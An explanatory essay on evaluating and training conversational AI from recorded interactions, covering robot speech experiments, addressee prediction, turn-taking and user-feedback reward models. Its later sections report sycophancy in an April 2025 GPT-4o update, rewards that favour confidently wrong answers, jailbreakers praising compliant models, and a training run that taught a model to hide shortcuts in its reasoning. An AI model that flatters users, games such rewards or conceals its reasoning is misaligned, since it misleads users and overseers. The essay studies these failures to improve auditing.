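Developers might draw a rule such as "keep spoken answers short" from a recording, but they still have to find out whether it helps. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of speaking on a small robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. They combined three speech speeds (slow, normal and fast) with either concise or detailed answers, which they set through an instruction to the robot's language model. The robot had more than 1,400 encounters with visitors over 12 days.

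The robot chose among the six settings by Thompson sampling, a method that uses promising options more often while still trying the others:

1. Each setting starts with two numbers, α and β, based on a few trial encounters.
2. Before an encounter, the software draws a random success rate for each setting from a Beta(α, β) distribution, which is wide when there have been few trials.
3. The robot uses the setting with the highest draw.
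4. A success adds one to that setting's α, and a failure adds one to its β.

The researchers repeated this with three definitions of success, using about 480 encounters for each. One definition used visitors' own ratings. For the other two, three of the researchers watched live and voted on the outcome.

| Definition of success | Setting with the highest success rate | Setting the robot used most |
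|---|---|---|
| The visitor gave a rating of at least 6 out of 7 | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) | Normal speed, detailed |
| The conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) | Normal speed, concise |
| The visitor spoke at least twice | Fast, detailed (59.8%) | Slow, concise |

When the robot gave fast, detailed answers, the visitor took a second turn in 70 of 117 encounters. When success instead meant a proper ending, the robot tried fast, detailed answers eight times and never succeeded. Eight attempts are few, but slow, detailed answers also failed all nine times the robot tried them.

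A conversation analyst would want to know why visitors spoke a second time, since some may have been enjoying the conversation and others may not have understood the first answer. The count includes both as successes, so a developer who relied on it could adopt a rule that makes the robot harder to understand.

### A test of who is being addressed

At Cédric's card table, a voice system would have needed to detect whether a remark was meant for it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability using recordings of four-person meetings. After each utterance, a model had to predict who the speaker was addressing and who would speak next, without access to anything that came later. Twelve people did the same for 347 of the utterances.

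| | Addressee correct | Change of speaker correct | Next speaker (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 75.0% | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound and video | 61.4% | 69.8% | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the transcript only | 59.6% | 69.5% | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sound, video and labels for the speaker's gaze | 64.1% | 71.3% | 62.6 |

Gemini did about as well without sound and video as with them. It did somewhat better when the researchers told it where the speaker was looking, although the video already contained that information. With so few utterances, some of these differences could be chance, but they suggest that the model used gaze poorly, which a developer could work on specifically.

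Gemini also had little advantage over much simpler software. On the full set of 4,051 utterances, it identified the addressee 55.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for a small classifier trained on features such as sentence length and the word "you", and 47.6% for always answering "the group". Newer models may do better. The human scores may also be too low, because the participants were not native English speakers and the recording stopped after every utterance.

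### Labelled examples of when a listener could speak

In Sacks and colleagues' account of turn-taking, someone else may start speaking at each point where a turn could be complete, but often nobody does. A model trained on recordings of who spoke when learns about the points where people started speaking, but gets little evidence about the points where they could have and didn't.

*Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026) uses data that include these unused openings. In an earlier experiment, 118 people listened to recorded turns and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt they could respond. Umair and de Ruiter matched the responses to the words in 55 turns and labelled 842 of 5,195 positions as openings.

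They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different amounts of this data. They scored it with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, since a false alarm could make a voice system interrupt.

| Openings in the training data | F0.5 on new turns |
|---|---|
| 152 | 0.14 |
| 303 | 0.27 |
| 505 | 0.15 |

More labels did not reliably improve the score. Models that only received instructions did no better, with a best score of 0.22.

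Umair and de Ruiter had more success with a method based on the finding that listeners predict where a turn is going. After each word, a language model writes several possible continuations, and software measures how similar they are in meaning. The method marks an opening when this similarity changes suddenly compared with the changes after the preceding words. It scored 0.545 on average across 2,304 variations, compared with about 0.32 for using the model's uncertainty about individual words.

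The comparison suggests that developers can sometimes gain more from an explanation of how people do something than from a few hundred examples of them doing it. However, the dataset was small and the fine-tuning results come from a single split of it, so thousands of labelled turns might give a different result. The better method also uses only text and currently takes a lot of resources to run during a live conversation.

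### Patterns and norms

Some conversation analysts would object even to a model that timed its turns perfectly. Graham Button argued in 1990 that computers can't take part in conversation because they use a different kind of rule. Chapman (1992), in *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules*, illustrates the difference with the rule that you shake hands with someone you have just met. You can break this rule, but it still applies to you, and the other person may think you rude if you do. A program's rules cause what the computer does, and the computer can't break them.

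Rudaz and colleagues apply the distinction between norms and regularities to models trained on recorded conversation. Turn-taking rules are norms that people hold each other to, so counting when people usually speak can't establish them. A model can learn from the recordings how likely a change of speaker is at any moment, but Rudaz and colleagues think it still doesn't use the norms that may explain why the speaker changes.

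This difference matters in practice, for example, when a listener has a chance to speak but doesn't take it. A record of who spoke doesn't show whether a quiet listener passed up such a chance or would have been interrupting.

Chapman agreed with Button that programming the rules of conversation directly into a computer turns them into something else. But whether this makes the computer easier to use is an engineering question that developers can answer only by trying it. Chapman also rejected Button's stronger claim that computers can't converse in principle, using an Ethernet network as an example. Only one computer on the network may transmit at a time, but none can detect when another is about to start. When two transmit at once, they detect the collision and send their messages again. The one-at-a-time rule applies even when the computers break it, and no computer contains a representation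 of it.

Chapman acknowledged that the Ethernet rule isn't a social norm, which leaves the hardest part of Button's objection unanswered. *On the nature of rules and conversation* (Fordham and Gilbert, 1995) argued that Button relied on too narrow an idea of computation, because computation also includes neural networks, where rules work very differently.

Matching people's conduct may well be enough for many products. Emma wanted someone to read her an article and would have had little reason to care whether the reader felt bound by a norm. New recordings could test whether matching conduct is enough for a given use. If people near a trained system talk to each other at normal volume, acknowledge what it says and rarely have to correct its timing, the engineers are right about that use.

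The objection would matter more if the system failed when the usual pattern broke down. Chapman suggests that being subject to norms would involve explaining one's actions, working with the other party to find and repair trouble, and negotiating unclear cases. An auditor could look for these behaviors after the system talks over someone, or when a group adopts an unusual rule, such as speaking in order of age.

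An apology alone would be weak evidence, since ChatGPT apologised for its answer about the number 9791 and then returned to it. The auditor would need to check whether the system's later turns changed to fit what people had told it. If they consistently did, a critic could still argue that the system had only learned a more complicated pattern. But that disagreement would be philosophical, because it would no longer be about a difference that users could notice.

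### Learning from what users write next

Training with rewards lets a company learn from far more conversations than analysts could label. Developers usually train a reward model to predict how good a reply is, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the model scores highly. Reward models normally learn from pairs of replies that people have compared, but *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on users' reactions in WildChat.

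In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The team therefore needed several steps to get usable data:

1. A language model sorted each reaction into one of five categories, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It used a neutral category when the evidence was weak.
2. Software moved about 12,310 neutral cases into a positive category because the user had reacted well to something similar within two turns.
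3. The language model looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels.
4. The team discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 examples.

In one test, the resulting reward model chose a correct answer over an incorrect one written in a more appealing style 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model tested. On another standard test, it did worse than most of the conventional models. Using it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised that model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while training with a conventional reward model raised the score to 60.4.

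Like *WildReward*, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) had a positive result. It reports that models trained on users' written feedback and conversation histories improved on reasoning and other tasks.

Without the 572 corrected labels, which made up about 0.3% of the data, a smaller version of the reward model preferred a justified refusal only 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%. It also preferred answers to harmless requests more often, because it now favoured answering almost regardless of the request. A developer who tested it only on harmless requests would have thought it had improved.

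Close reading can reveal a weakness in the categories. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a mildly positive reaction because it shows engagement. In the WildChat conversation about murders, the user's last question was relevant but was probably a check on an answer that looked wrong.

### How noisy the reactions are

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines users' reactions in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. It uses four categories of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information. Conversation analysts would call most of these repair.

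Human annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini found about 36% of the feedback in fully annotated conversations, and about 40% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. If a company used such labels for training, some of its training data would be wrong.

User feedback can mislead training even when it is labeled correctly. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise came from people trying to "jailbreak" a model, or get it to ignore its safety rules, who praised it when it complied. Training a model to produce responses that earn praise would reinforce the behavior developers were trying to prevent.

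The team also tested several ways of training on feedback. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, using WildChat data. For the last two rows, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer wherever a user had reacted badly, and the team trained Vicuna on those answers.

| Training | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Longer tasks (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage replies that users liked and discourage those they disliked | 6.15 | 24.3 |
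| Learn from new answers written without seeing the user's feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Learn from new answers written after seeing the user's feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Information about what the user had objected to improved performance on short questions but worsened it on longer tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer tasks already contain clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow them less closely. A correction is also specific to its conversation, so "make it shorter" can be useful feedback on one answer but poor advice for most others.

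### When training rewards silence

Peng and colleagues discarded most reactions that expressed no opinion, but the system described in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses them. It subtracts points for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and adds points for words such as "thanks" or "continue". It also treats the exchange as more favourable if the user carries on without correcting the reply or repeating a preference. It gives the score less weight when the new message has little in common with what came before.

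The system uses these scores to learn which of a user's stored preferences to apply, so a mistake would probably do limited damage. The risk is greater if developers use the same principle to train how a model answers. Suppose a model can answer difficult questions in two styles. The following numbers are invented.

| | Confident style | Careful style that states its doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 40% | 30% |
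| Wrong answers that users challenge | 10% | 50% |
| All answers that users challenge | 4% | 15% |
| Average reward if no complaint earns +1 and a complaint −1 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Average reward if a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Rewarding the absence of complaints favours the confident style, even though that style is wrong more often, because users complain less when they have no reason to check. This can happen without the model intending to deceive users, since training makes the higher-scoring style more common. In the revised WildChat analysis, about half of all conversations contained a failure that the user gave no overt sign of noticing, so these rewards could be wrong very often.

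Users may also be silent because they have adapted to the system, as when Emma stopped acknowledging ChatGPT. A reward based on interruptions would wrongly count the user's adaptation as an improvement in the system.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that signs of approval can mislead training too. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and could encourage anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

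In an explanation published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the model's agreeableness in check. The explanation doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed on their own. Unlike silence, a thumbs-up is a deliberate sign of approval, but both signals depend on what pleases the user at that moment, and flattery can please the user without improving the answer.

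OpenAI released the new version after its automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement. Analysts could have followed up the testers' impressions by examining conversations in which a user was wrong or upset.

Penalties can have a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. As a result, the model learned to discuss shortcuts less openly and to leave more of them unmentioned.

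### Keeping some recordings out of training

Developers should treat a user's silence after a reply as missing information unless other evidence shows that the reply worked. They can fact-check a random sample of answers and use the results in the reward. They also need to separately test rare cases where users' reactions are likely to mislead, such as justified refusals.

User approval can still be one measure among several. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model on the heart reactions that people gave to a chatbot's replies. The model predicted how often users would react this way to ten past updates, with a correlation of 0.95. But the paper recommends combining the model's score with checks of helpfulness, accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the score alone would mostly reward a positive tone.

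An auditor outside the team training the model should hold back some recordings that developers never use for training, choosing rewards or adjusting the software that labels failures. Otherwise, a good result could mean only that the system had learned to handle those particular conversations. If the auditor shows the team a recording to help them fix a fault, that recording can no longer serve as an independent test of the fix.

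After a major update, the auditor also needs new recordings. These should include different kinds of conversation partner, since the same model can behave differently with each. In conversations between models, Zhang and colleagues found that one version of Llama hedged in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself, but in only 16% of its replies to versions trained differently.

The auditor should also compare complaints with errors. Suppose users challenged 50 of 100 known wrong answers before an update and 20 of 100 afterwards. Complaints would fall by 60%, which could look like an improvement even though the model had made just as many mistakes. The auditor could then read the 80 unchallenged answers to find out whether the new version had become more flattering, more confident or harder to check.
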